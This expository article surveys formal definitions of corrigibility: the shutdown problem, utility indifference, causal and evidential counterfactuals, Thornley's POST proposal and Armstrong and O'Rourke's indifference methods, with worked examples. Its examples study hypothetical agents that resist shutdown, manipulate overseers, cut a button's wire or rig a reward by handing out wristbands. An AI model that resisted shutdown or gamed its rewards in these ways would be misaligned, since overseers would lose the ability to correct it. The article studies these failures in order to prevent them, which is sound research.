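# Causal, evidential and policy-level counterfactuals in formal definitions of corrigibility

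## A shutdown button and three ways to ask "what if it is pressed?"

An artificial intelligence system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people entitled to correct it, including being switched off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion and gave an informal definition with four parts. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least to report that they have broken. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Below, *overseer* means the person or people entitled to correct the agent.

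An agent that maximises expected utility does none of this by default. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is after the action. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. For almost any utility function, expected utility is higher if the agent keeps running, so actions that prevent a shutdown tend to score higher. In this literature, an "incentive" to prevent shutdown means only that. Soares and colleagues reject the idea of subtracting a penalty for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would still gain from any influence over its programmers that falls outside the penalty's definition of deception, and its ordinary planning would include a search for such influence. They want a utility function under which the agent gains nothing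 from influencing its programmers in these ways.

The formal definitions that followed all refer to what would happen if the overseer did or did not press a shutdown button. There are several ways to compute this, and they give different results for the same agent.

### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues work with a model of three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. The overseer then presses the button or leaves it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o; some of the possible observations indicate a press, and the set of these is called Press. Last, the agent takes a second action, a2. For each first action the agent has a probability p(o; a1) of making observation o afterwards. It plans backwards, settling first what it would do at the end:

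A2(a1, o) = the a2 that maximises U(a1, o, a2)

A1 = the a1 that maximises the sum, over all o, of p(o; a1) × U(a1, o, A2(a1, o))

The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is a first attempt at writing down their goals; it may be mistaken, which is why they want a button. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues simply assume that U_S exists and admit that this is unrealistic, since an agent in the middle of putting up a building could endanger people nearby if it dropped control of its machinery at once. The problem is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

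1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the third desideratum from his statement of the problem because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. For example, an agent that reports a fault in its own plan makes a press more likely, and few overseers would object. The desideratum has to distinguish such a report from an attempt to trick them into pressing the button, and much of the later disagreement is about how to do this.

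### Why a plain switch fails

The simplest combination makes U equal to U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is. Suppose U_S equals c when the agent shuts down after a press and something less when it does not. The agent then always shuts down once it observes a press, which satisfies the first desideratum. The difficulty is choosing c. Doubling U_S or adding 100 to it makes no difference to an agent that maximises U_S alone, but it can change the behaviour of an agent that maximises U, because that agent weighs c against the utility it can get from U_N.

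Suppose the agent has an honest action that is worth 10 under U_N if no press follows, and after which the overseer presses with probability 0.5. A manipulative action is worth only 9 because it takes a little effort, but it lowers the probability of a press to 0.1. If shutdown is worth 2, the honest action has expected utility 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and the manipulative one has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent prevents the press. Now suppose shutdown is worth 20 and a third action, also worth 9 if no press follows, raises the probability of a press to 0.9. Its expected utility is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, compared with 15 for the honest action, so the agent causes the press.

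| First action | Value if no press | Chance of a press | Total if shutdown pays 2 | Total if it pays 10 | Total if it pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Prevents the press | 9 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Causes the press | 9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

Soares and colleagues prove both halves in general. Their Theorem 1 concerns any first action that costs something under U_N and makes a press less likely than some default action does: there is a threshold such that, whenever c lies below it, the agent takes the costly action. Theorem 2 is the mirror image, with a threshold above which the agent pays to make a press more likely. The proof of the first is a piece of bookkeeping. Compared with the default, the preventing action gains

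(extra probability of no press) × (its value under U_N − c) − (default probability of no press) × (its cost)

which in the example is 0.4 × (9 − c) − 0.5 × 1. The gain is positive as long as c is below 7.75. The same sum for the action that causes a press turns positive once c exceeds 10.25.

The agent chooses the honest action when c lies between the two thresholds. Soares and colleagues point to one such value, the most the agent could get under U_N without a press, which is 10 here. The safe range shrinks as the manipulative actions give up less utility. If the two were worth 9.9 instead of 9, it would run only from 9.775 to 10.025. A programmer who has to fix c in advance must also know what the agent will be able to achieve, which nobody can foresee for a capable system, as *Utility indifference* points out (an article on Arbital, a former website about mathematics and AI alignment).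 Even a perfect choice of c can stop working if the agent's prospects change. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that starts out indifferent between running and stopping wins the lottery, expects far more from U_N than before, and so acquires an incentive to prevent its shutdown.

The second failure may be worse. An agent that cannot reach its own button, and that gets very high utility from shutdown, could deliberately cause harm to make the overseer press it.

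Similar problems can arise without the crude way of joining the two functions. Elliott Thornley has a theorem, which Thorstad restates, that drops the sums and starts from conditions on the agent's preferences, such as that they are transitive and that the agent favours a higher chance of what it prefers. In a state where the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, it will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably cause it if it prefers what it expects with one. The theorem depends heavily on the condition that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural replies deny this condition, and he argues more broadly that such theorems need substantial further assumptions before they support claims about existential risk. *Core Safety Values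 for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has a more sweeping proposition, that no single reward function whose discounted sum an agent maximises can meet all five criteria across a whole class of decision problems. The class includes a shutdown action that yields zero for ever after and a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a large constant. This result does not rule out a particular reward function behaving well in a particular setting, which is mostly what the proposals for repairing the plain switch aim for.

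### Conditioning and intervening

Soares and colleagues next examine a repair that replaces the fixed c with a correction term that depends on the agent's first action. To calculate this term, they need to know what the agent can expect if the button is pressed and what it can expect if it is not. In the table above, "if" is unambiguous because the button is the only uncertain thing, so learning that it was not pressed tells us nothing else. Real overseers press the button for reasons, so learning whether they pressed it also gives evidence about those reasons, and "if" becomes ambiguous.

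A causal graph makes the ambiguity easy to see. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no cycles. Suppose the variables are whether the agent's plan is faulty, whether the overseer presses the button, and how things turn out. An arrow runs from the plan to the press, because the overseer inspects the plan, and another runs from the plan to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) distinguishes observing a variable from intervening on it. Someone who observes a variable sees the value its normal causes produced, and so learns about those causes too. Someone who intervenes sets the variable by a process that overrides its normal causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. To represent an intervention on the graph, one deletes the arrows into the variable and keeps all the others. Interventions are usually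 written do(...).

Suppose a plan is faulty with probability 0.2, and the overseer presses the button with probability 0.9 if the plan is faulty and 0.1 if it is sound. The button is not pressed in 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 of cases, of which faulty plans account for only 0.02. The evidential reading conditions on no press, which lowers the chance of a fault to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 2.7%, because the overseer's decision not to press is evidence that the plan is sound. The causal reading uses do(no press), which leaves the button unpressed regardless of the overseer's judgement. The absence of a press is then no evidence about the plan, so the chance of a fault remains 20%.

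The gap can change what the agent does. Suppose a risky plan is worth 10 under U_N if it is sound and 0 if it is faulty, while a dull plan is always worth 9. An agent that scores plans by conditioning on no press values the risky plan at about 9.73 and takes it. One that scores them under do(no press) values it at 8 and takes the dull plan. Both figures differ from the risky plan's plain expected utility, which is 0.74 × 9.73, or 7.2, plus whatever the agent gets in the 26% of cases where the overseer presses. Conditioning also allows what critics call managing the news, where the agent acts to make good news more likely given no press without making the good outcome itself more likely.

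Philosophers often reserve the word "counterfactual" for a further question, asked after the fact, such as what would have happened if the overseer had not pressed the button. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes updating on what occurred first and then intervening. Updating on the press raises the probability of a fault to 0.18 / 0.26, about 69%, and imagining the button unpressed doesn't change it. An agent choosing its first action has no press to update on yet, so the candidate probabilities for that choice are 2.7% and 20%.

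### Asking about every overseer

Both calculations assume a single overseer with known habits. A policy-level definition instead requires a property to hold for every overseer in a stated set. In the example, the set might contain one overseer who always presses the button, one who never presses it and one who presses it only when there is a fault.

One agent shuts down exactly when it observes a press. A second ignores the button, checks its own plan infallibly, and shuts down exactly when it finds a fault. Under the overseer who presses only on faults, both agents stop in the same 20% of cases. Under the one who always presses, the first agent always stops and the second defies the overseer 80% of the time. Under the one who never presses, the first carries out every faulty plan and the second carries out none. Whether an agent passes therefore depends on the set of overseers and on the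 property demanded. If the property is obedience, the first agent passes with all three overseers. If it is never carrying out a faulty plan, the second agent does.

This reading can be combined with the other two. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) calls an agent obedient if it shuts down with probability 1 under do(H = 0), where H = 0 means that the overseer requests a shutdown (here, by pressing the button). The paper also defines a weaker version, which requires only that the agent never fail to shut down after receiving a request. If the overseer never presses the button, every agent satisfies the weaker version, including one that would ignore any request. The stronger definition excludes such an agent because do(H = 0) overrides whatever rule the overseer follows. For the same reason, an agent that is obedient with one overseer remains obedient when another with different habits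 takes over.

### Which event the "if" is about

Definitions also differ in the variable they alter. The model of Soares and colleagues alters the signal the agent receives, so a press matters only as an observation o in the set Press. Carey and Everitt use a longer chain. The agent's first decision influences the overseer's request H, and H influences the agent's second decision. That decision influences S, which records whether the agent and any subagents have shut down, and S influences the overseer's utility. Other variables can come between these.

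Suppose the agent's first action is to cut the wire between the button and its receiver. If we set the signal to "pressed" by intervention, the agent shuts down and passes the test, because the intervention removes the signal's dependence on the wire. If we instead intervene to make the overseer press the button, the signal never arrives, so the agent keeps running and fails. Conditioning on the signal being "pressed" gives no answer, because that signal has probability zero once the wire is cut.

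The agent's response needs its own variable, S, for similar reasons. An agent may decide to stop while a subagent it built earlier keeps working, and an overseer who cuts the power stops the agent whatever it decides. Carey and Everitt also use S to ask how the overseer would fare if the agent shut down, whether or not anyone had asked it to. An agent can obey every press and still leave the overseer badly off in this hypothetical, if it has first made the overseer so dependent on it that pressing the button would do too much harm.

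## Conditioning on the button: utility indifference

The plain switch fails because the agent expects different utility depending on whether the button is pressed. Utility indifference removes this difference by adding a correction term to the agent's utility after a press. The agent then has no reason to give up anything, however little, to change the chance of a press. This is the best argument for the approach, and it does not require anyone to list the ways an agent could interfere with the button or the person who presses it.

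### Armstrong's offset

The idea goes back to Stuart Armstrong's report *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagines a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the slightest hint that it is turning on humanity. The threat does not prevent misbehavior, because the system can first seize the explosives, the detonator or the person, which adds only slight difficulty for a very capable system. If the system valued its own destruction exactly as much as success, seizing the detonator would bring no benefit and would add a step that could go wrong, so the system would most likely leave the detonator alone.

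One could try to set the utility of destruction by hand. To do that, a programmer would have to know how much utility the system expects from turning on humanity, and anyone who knew this would simply set that utility to zero or minus infinity. Armstrong's construction works without such knowledge. Let u be the system's utility function, whatever it may be, and let X be an event that comes out 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Armstrong groups together all the possible worlds that share one history up to X. Each group E splits into E1, where X comes out 1, and E0, where it comes out 0. Write U(E1) for the expected utility of u given that the world lies in E1, and U(E0) likewise. The new utility function v equals u everywhere except in worlds where X = 1, and there

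v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

The subtraction makes the average over E1 zero and the addition makes it equal to the average over E0, so v has the same expected value over E0 and E1. Armstrong proves that an agent maximising v makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of p. If X = 1 sets off the explosives, the agent plans without regard to how likely they are to go off.

*What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?*, an online discussion of the proposal, gives the example of a paperclip-making agent that can either make 1000 paperclips and then face the explosives, or make 999, survive and make 2 more. An ordinary maximiser chooses the second option, for a total of 1001. The indifferent agent "acts as if it doesn't believe the explosives will work". It values the first option at 1000 plus the number it could make if the explosives failed, and chooses it if that number is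 more than one.

Armstrong would like X to be a quantum measurement, or at least a coin toss in a chaotic environment. That keeps p constant and stops the agent from working out the result in advance. If the agent became certain that X would come out 1, the correction would require the average utility of worlds with total probability zero, which is zero divided by zero. A quantum event also has no earlier causes to learn about, so conditioning on X = 0 gives the same answer as setting X = 0 from outside, unlike with an overseer's button press.

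The independence of X also helps with implementation. People could not sort all possible worlds by their history, so the agent would have to, which Armstrong warns is potentially dangerous. But the sorting can start out coarse. If the agent balances the two sides for a group of histories, its calculation remains correct when it later learns to tell them apart. People who have only a rough version of u can therefore check that the two sides still match. Armstrong expects a system that rewrites its own utility function to carry the correction over into the new one, but he notes that nothing guarantees this.

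Arbital restates the proposal for a pair of utility functions. After a press, the agent receives U_S + θ, where θ is the most it could expect under U_N minus the most it could expect under U_S. If shutdown has utility 2 in the opening example, θ is 8, which gives the middle case of the earlier table.

But a θ fixed at the start becomes outdated when the agent's prospects change, as happened with the agent that won the lottery. Soares and colleagues add the reverse case, in which the agent's prospects under U_N collapse and it causes a button press to escape the loss. Recalculating θ over time creates another problem, according to an argument that Arbital credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. Either the agent disapproves of the values of θ that its later self will use, or it takes those values into account in advance. In the second case, a larger θ compensates for worse prospects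 under U_S, so the agent stops caring about U_S.

### The correction term f(a1)

Soares and colleagues let the correction depend on the agent's first action. Their combined utility function is

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if o is not in Press

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if o is in Press

They choose f so that, for every first action, the agent expects the same from both cases:

E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_S + f(a1) | press; a1]

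The expression on the left is what the agent expects under U_N after taking a1, conditional on an observation that does not indicate a press. Once a1 is settled, f(a1) is a constant, so it can move outside the expectation:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

The term before the minus sign is a bonus that gives the agent, after a press, the utility it would have expected without one, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The term after the minus sign is a penalty that takes away the utility the agent expected from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press. The agent calculates both from its own probabilities, so the programmers don't have to choose c in advance.

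For the three actions of the opening example the sums come out as follows.

| First action | Value if no press | f(a1) if shutdown pays 2 | f(a1) if shutdown pays 20 | Total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 8 | −10 | 10 |
| Prevents the press | 9 | 7 | −11 | 9 |
| Causes the press | 9 | 7 | −11 | 9 |

The honest action now scores 10 and both manipulative ones score 9, regardless of the utility of shutdown or the probability that the button is pressed. The honest action would still score highest if the manipulative ones scored 9.999.

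Calculating f(a1) requires knowing which final action a2 the agent would choose, and the agent chooses a2 to maximise U, which contains f. Soares and colleagues resolve this apparent circularity by observing that f(a1) is the same whichever a2 the agent takes. Adding the same amount to the value of every available final action cannot change which is best, so after a press the agent picks the a2 that maximises U_S alone. One can therefore work out the final actions first and then calculate f. Their Theorem 3 follows, which states that an agent that observes a press chooses its last action exactly as a U_S-maximiser would. This satisfies the desideratum that the agent should shut down when asked.

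Theorem 4 covers the choice of the first action. Let v_N(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1], which is the agent's expected utility given no press. Given a press, its expected utility is E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1). The penalty in f(a1) cancels the first term and leaves the bonus, which is also v_N(a1). Since the two values are equal, their average doesn't depend on the probability of a press. The agent therefore prefers whichever first action has the higher v_N, and it will not accept even a small loss in v_N to make a press more or less likely.

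By Theorem 5, the agent acts exactly as a U_N-maximiser that takes it as given that the button will not be pressed, until it observes the button. If the button is not pressed, the agent continues to act as a U_N-maximiser.

"Takes it as given" here means conditioning. A utility-indifferent agent therefore scores the risky plan from the opening section at 9.73 and prefers it to the dull one, even though it knows that one in five such plans is faulty. The chance that the overseer will stop the plan doesn't lower its score, because the correction term gives the agent the same 9.73 after a press.

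The theorems show that the agent won't give up utility to influence the button, but it may still influence the button as a side effect. If an action worth 10.1 under U_N happens to block the signal, the agent prefers it to the honest action worth 10. If the blocking action is also worth exactly 10, the agent is indifferent between the two. As in Armstrong's story, the protection depends on interference lowering the agent's utility.

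Carey and Everitt cite proofs that indifference methods remove the agent's instrumental control incentive on the overseer's request, meaning its incentive to influence the request as a way to raise its own utility. Soares and colleagues are more critical of their own construction. They say that it meets the requirement to otherwise maximise U_N only under a suitable reading of "otherwise", that the agent can still gain by arranging for the button to be pressed if it has bad luck, and that the agent will not spend resources to make its subagents obey a shutdown.

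### Giving each case a fixed weight

The correction term makes the chance of a press irrelevant by equalising the two cases. Another way to get the same irrelevance is to leave the cases unequal and refuse to let their weights move. Arbital calls this naive utility mixing. Before the button's state is known, the agent scores an action a as

0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a]

The designer fixes the weights at 0.75 and 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press. If shutdown has utility 2, the honest action scores 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 and each manipulative action scores 7.25. If shutdown has utility 20, the scores are 12.5 and 11.75. The margin is the same in both cases because the utility of shutdown is the same for every action.

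The agent with f(a1) makes its first choice by an extreme version of this rule, with a weight of 1 on no press and 0 on a press. If the weight on a press is positive, how well a shutdown would go still matters to the agent, whereas f(a1) removes that consideration. Both rules condition within each case, so fixing the weights doesn't stop the agent from improving a case by changing which circumstances fall into it.

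Arbital criticizes the rule as ad hoc. Expected utility normally uses the agent's real probabilities throughout, and replacing one of them with a constant could disrupt how the agent learns from evidence or make its present plans conflict with its later ones. In the simplest form of a refinement by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, the agent looks for an action and a probability q such that the action is best when the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at q, and taking the action makes the actual chance q. In the opening example, the honest action is best for every q below 1 and leads to a press half the time, so the honest action with q = 0.5 qualifies. Arbital expects that in other cases no such pair exists, because each choice changes the probability and the new probability changes the choice.

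### Ignoring how long the agent will run

Thornley's theorem from the opening section is a problem only for an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents without such a preference. A trajectory is a complete course of events up to shutdown, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has a preference between the two trajectories in many pairs of the same length, but in no pair of different lengths.

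Having no preference between two trajectories is weaker than rating them equally. An agent that rates them equally will choose whichever one comes with an extra paperclip. A POST agent still has no preference after the paperclip is added, provided the trajectories differ in length.

Thornley models actions with uncertain results as lotteries over trajectories. Two lotteries are "same-length" if they give positive probability to the same set of trajectory lengths, even when the probabilities are very different. Thornley argues that a competent agent always faces lotteries of this kind, because an agent that gave some length zero probability could never revise that estimate, whatever the evidence, and would accept ruinous bets against it. So a choice between allowing shutdown and resisting it is still a choice between same-length lotteries, and POST does not leave the agent choosing at random.

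In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it gives up one paperclip now but will probably run for a second step.

| Action | Chance of stopping after one step | Paperclips if so | Chance of stopping after two steps | Paperclips if so | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

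An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown. But allowing shutdown scores higher at each length, with 1 against 0 at one and 3 against 2 at the other. Thornley calls an agent neutral if it always chooses an option that is at least as good at every length and better at some length, so a neutral agent allows shutdown.

Deriving neutrality from POST requires further assumptions. POST and three conditions on rational preference imply that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference among several outcomes will not give anything up to shift the odds between them. For example, if a wheel spin decides the flavour of a free ice cream, someone with no favourite flavour would not pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lotteries of different lengths would not give anything up to shift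 the odds between them by resisting shutdown.

Comparing case by case can be a mistake. Thornley discusses an example of James Joyce's in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. You would rather not have paid whether you find the windscreen intact or smashed. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, and you prefer paying and keeping the windscreen to saving the money and losing it. The POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run with fewer paperclips per step over a shorter one, so comparing case by case is sound for this agent.

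Neutrality does not rank two options when each is better at some run length. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Spending now is better if shutdown comes at once, and investing is better if it does not. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, neutrality+, which the agent satisfies by choosing the option with the highest sum of expected utilities across lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Spending scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The proof assumes that preferences are transitive and that the agent stays indifferent between two lotteries when they become parts of larger ones. Adding utilities across lengths also requires a common scale, which trainers set by making the agent indifferent between particular gambles, such as a coin flip that may add a dollar to a short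 run and another that may add one to a long run.

By adjusting the scale, trainers can make the agent behave as if the lengths had any fixed set of probabilities they choose. Neutrality+ is therefore similar to the fixed-weight rule. It has one case for each possible shutdown time, while the rule has only a pressed and an unpressed case, and it uses conditional expectations within each. Thornley compares it with Armstrong's proposal. Armstrong's agent behaves as if shutdown will not happen, so it makes long-term investments even when it will almost certainly stop before they pay off, and it has no incentive to preserve its ability to respond to a shutdown command. A neutral+ agent instead behaves as if it cannot affect when shutdown happens.

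Conditional expectations make a difference in a case that Thornley admits is awkward. Suppose that an agent that has resisted shutdown and is still running takes this as evidence of its own power, and so expects 10 paperclips in total instead of 2. Resisting is now better at the longer length, so neutrality no longer forbids it. With equal scales, neutrality+ even favours it, by 0 + 10 to 1 + 3. The agent expects more only because it considers just the cases in which it turned out to be powerful, and nothing about the second step has improved. Thornley replies that still running after allowing shutdown is good news too, since it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals, and he expects this to outweigh the news about power. He also argues that survival after a feeble attempt to resist is better evidence of power than survival after a serious one. The agent would then choose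 the feeble attempt, which in his numbers raises its chance of continuing from 0.1 to 0.1001. Thornley offers these arguments as reasons to expect the problem to be small. Neutral agents can also still use the related trick of committing in advance to resist only after good news.

Rubi Hudson, who sets out a rival construction in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), objects to the weights themselves. Hudson argues that Thornley's approach can reduce performance and falls short of corrigibility because it treats very small probabilities of persisting through a shutdown command as guaranteed. "Guaranteed" is a little strong, since a neutral+ agent gives each length only a share of the total, but that share does not shrink when the length becomes improbable. Suppose an overseer is about to stop an agent, which has a 0.1% chance of running one more step. The agent can spend its current step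 tidying up, which is worth 1 whether it stops or continues, or preparing for the next step, which is worth 0 if it stops and 10 if it continues. The expected values are 1 and 0.01. With equal scales, the neutrality+ scores are 2 and 10, so the agent prepares.

Thornley gives a more striking example of lost performance. An agent can work, which earns its user $1 and leaves a 99% chance of earning another $100, or steal $2, with a 99% chance that someone shuts it down before it can earn more. Working has an expected value of $100 and stealing $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing yields more whether the agent is shut down ($2 against $1) or not ($102 against $101).

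Thornley's replies to this worry about recklessness do not mention Hudson, but they bear on the objection. Thornley argues that any agent not fully aligned with people will sometimes choose badly, and this one at least lets people shut it down. People can then retrain it so that stealing counts as 0, after which working wins at both lengths. This is a fair answer where the bad choice does limited damage, but it helps less with irreversible harm, since the retraining comes afterwards. Thornley's adjustable scales can also lower the weight on later steps. But trainers set the scales before anyone knows when the overseer will want to stop the agent, and a weight low enough to deal with an imminent shutdown would make the agent neglect its longer projects the rest of the time.

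The proposal does come with a training method. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, to train agents to collect coins in gridworlds, simple games on a grid. Some squares hold buttons that delay shutdown. The agents learned to choose among the available run lengths at close to equal rates, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they chose. This supports the claim that trainers can instil POST in simple agents. Thornley's argument predicts that more capable agents will refuse to give anything up for better odds of a longer run, but that is a different test from choosing evenly between lengths.

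## Compensating the agent for the goal it gives up

The correction term f(a1) can credit the agent with more than a plan is worth, because it counts the absence of a press as good news about the plan. Other proposals keep the press and imagine a different response to it. When the overseer asks for a shutdown, the designers work out what the agent could still achieve under U_N from its current state if it carried on, and credit it with that amount for stopping.

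### Paying for a change of destination

Suppose Bob is walking to Tower Bridge, where he will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob's destination becomes St Paul's Cathedral, and a device estimates how long he needs to reach each place from where he is, then raises or lowers his pay by £1 for each minute of difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 to make up for the ten minutes he will lose.

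Bob gains nothing by hiding the transmitter, pressing the button himself or distracting Alice. The payment stays right if traffic slows him down, because it depends on conditions at the moment of the press. The device doesn't have to calculate the payment itself. Bob's contract could list his pay for every place and time at which a press might reach him, or an actuary could work it out afterwards. Bob also ignores the chance of a press when he chooses his route, so he won't spend even an extra minute on one that passes close to both places.

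A reader of the paper by Soares and colleagues suggested the corresponding change to their utility function. In its corrected form it is

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if o is not in Press

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + max_b U_N(a1, o, b) − max_b U_S(a1, o, b) if o is in Press

Here b runs over the final actions open to the agent, so max_b U_N(a1, o, b) is the most it could still get under U_N after taking a1 and observing o. Both maxima are fixed once the agent has seen o, so after a press it maximises U_S and shuts down, as it does with f(a1). Its utility from shutting down then equals the amount subtracted, and only max_b U_N(a1, o, b) remains. If there is no press, the agent maximises U_N directly and gets the same expression. Every observation is therefore worth max_b U_N(a1, o, b), whether or not it belongs to Press, and the agent chooses the first action that maximises

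the sum, over all o, of p(o; a1) × max_b U_N(a1, o, b)

A plain U_N-maximiser would calculate exactly this if it expected to keep pursuing U_N after a press. The agent gives presses their real probability but plans as though it would ignore them.

The risky plan from the opening section, worth 10 if sound and 0 if faulty, shows the difference from f(a1). After a press, the plan has only about a 31% chance of being sound, so continuing would have an expected value of 3.08.

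| Correction | Credit without a press (74% of cases) | Credit after a press (26% of cases) | Value of the risky plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(a1), one amount for every press | 9.73 | 9.73 | 9.73 |
| Per-observation bonus | 9.73 | 3.08 | 8 |

The agent with the per-observation bonus values the risky plan at 8, its true worth when nobody stops it, because the bad cases that prompt a press still count as bad. The calculation under do(no press) also gave 8. The dull plan is worth 9, so the agent chooses it.

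The two calculations can give different results, because this agent imagines ignoring the press, not the press never happening. The bonus therefore compensates it for its own shutdown but not for the press's other effects. Suppose an overseer who presses the button also sends the building crew home, which lowers U_N by 3 whatever the agent does next. In the opening example, the honest action leads to a press half the time and the preventing action one time in ten. The honest action is now worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 and the preventing action 9 − 0.3 = 8.7, so the agent prevents the press.

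### Three uses of the same idea

The per-observation bonus is a special case of a more general method. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give methods for three aims: making rewards depend on events without giving the agent a motive to manipulate them, making an agent act as if some event could never happen, and changing smoothly from one reward function to another. Their reward functions score complete histories of the agent's observations and actions. The indicator I_X of an event X equals 1 on histories where X happened, 0 on histories where it did not, and a value in between where the history leaves this uncertain. They call X unriggable if the agent's choice of policy cannot change its probability.

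The running example is a robot at a concert. Half the people arriving are old enough to drink, and the robot can tell from appearance whether someone is old enough two times in three. It can give someone a wristband, withhold one, or ask for identification, which reduces its reward by 1. Human staff check 1% of the people it does not check itself, correct any wrong decision, and subtract 1 from its reward for each. Later the same robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. If it were rewarded only for its work at the door, it would give wristbands to people who look old enough. Because it is rewarded for both jobs, it gives them to everyone, which yields an average of 0.99 per person, against about 0.50 for the honest policy of going by appearance.

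For the aim of event-dependent rewards, the basic formula is

R = I_X0 × R0 + I_X1 × R1

with a further term for each further event. It is safe if the events are unriggable, but the robot can rig who has a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two substitutes. The *policy counterfactual* replaces "has a wristband" with "would have one if the robot always asked for identification". That depends only on the person's age, so extra wristbands no longer make a drink worth more. Always asking would be a poor policy to follow, with an expected reward of −1, but the robot only has to imagine it. The drawback is that the reward now depends on a hypothetical wristband. People who want to steer the agent through the real event lose that control.

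The *causal counterfactual* restores the control by using a rare process that the robot cannot influence. A drink scores 1 if human staff checked the person and found valid identification, −1 if they checked and found none, and 0 if they did not check. Staff always leave a checked person with the correct wristband. So whenever a drink counts, the wristband matches the person's age, and the robot gains nothing by handing out false ones. The robot usually can't tell whether staff made a check, so at the bar it still has to rely on the wristband it sees. In general, the method requires two unriggable events, Y0 and Y1. Y1 must never be more probable than the lowest probability the agent could give X, and Y0 must never be more probable than the lowest probability it could give the absence of X. The agent must also never be able to rule out both events, and each event must be independent of the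 reward attached to it. Once X is certain whatever the agent does, the agent maximises R1, and once X is impossible it maximises R0. The staff checks really take place, so despite its name the method is not an intervention on a graph.

For the aim of effective disbelief, the designers pay a constant c whenever an unriggable event Z occurs:

R' = I_Z × c + (1 − I_Z) × R

An agent that maximises R' behaves like an R-maximiser that considers Z impossible. Its expected reward is P(Z) · c + P(not Z) · E[R | not Z]. It cannot change either probability, so only E[R | not Z] matters to its choices. If c applies whenever a coin lands heads, the agent will bet on tails at any odds. R' is a simpler form of Armstrong's offset and, like the offset, conditions on the event. If Z is "the staff do not check", the robot acts as if they always will check, so it becomes honest.

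The aim of a smooth change, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call a seamless transition, brings back Bob's payment. An agent maximises R until time t and R' afterwards. Just after the switch it receives a single corrective reward

C = V*(R, h) − V(R', π, h)

where h is the history so far, V*(R, h) is the most the agent could expect under R from there, and V(R', π, h) is what it expects under R' from the policy π that it will actually follow. Before the switch, the agent expects V(R', π, h) from the new reward function and C from the correction, which add up to V*(R, h). It therefore acts optimally for R up to the switch, including long-term plans that the switch will cut short, and optimally for R' after it. Suppose the robot switches from its door reward to its bar reward. The correction removes in advance whatever the bar would pay for extra wristbands, so the robot is honest at the door and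 then serves everyone who has one.

This correction is fragile because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting C from its own reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less, (1 − ε) × V(R', π, h), which leaves the agent a small share ε of the new goal's value. But this share also gives it a small incentive to prepare for the new goal in ways that score worse under the old one. In the robot example, giving a wristband to someone who looks too young adds 1/300 to the robot's expected penalty at the door and almost ε to its total from the bar. Once ε exceeds about 0.0034, the robot gives wristbands to everyone again.

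### Holtman's balancing term

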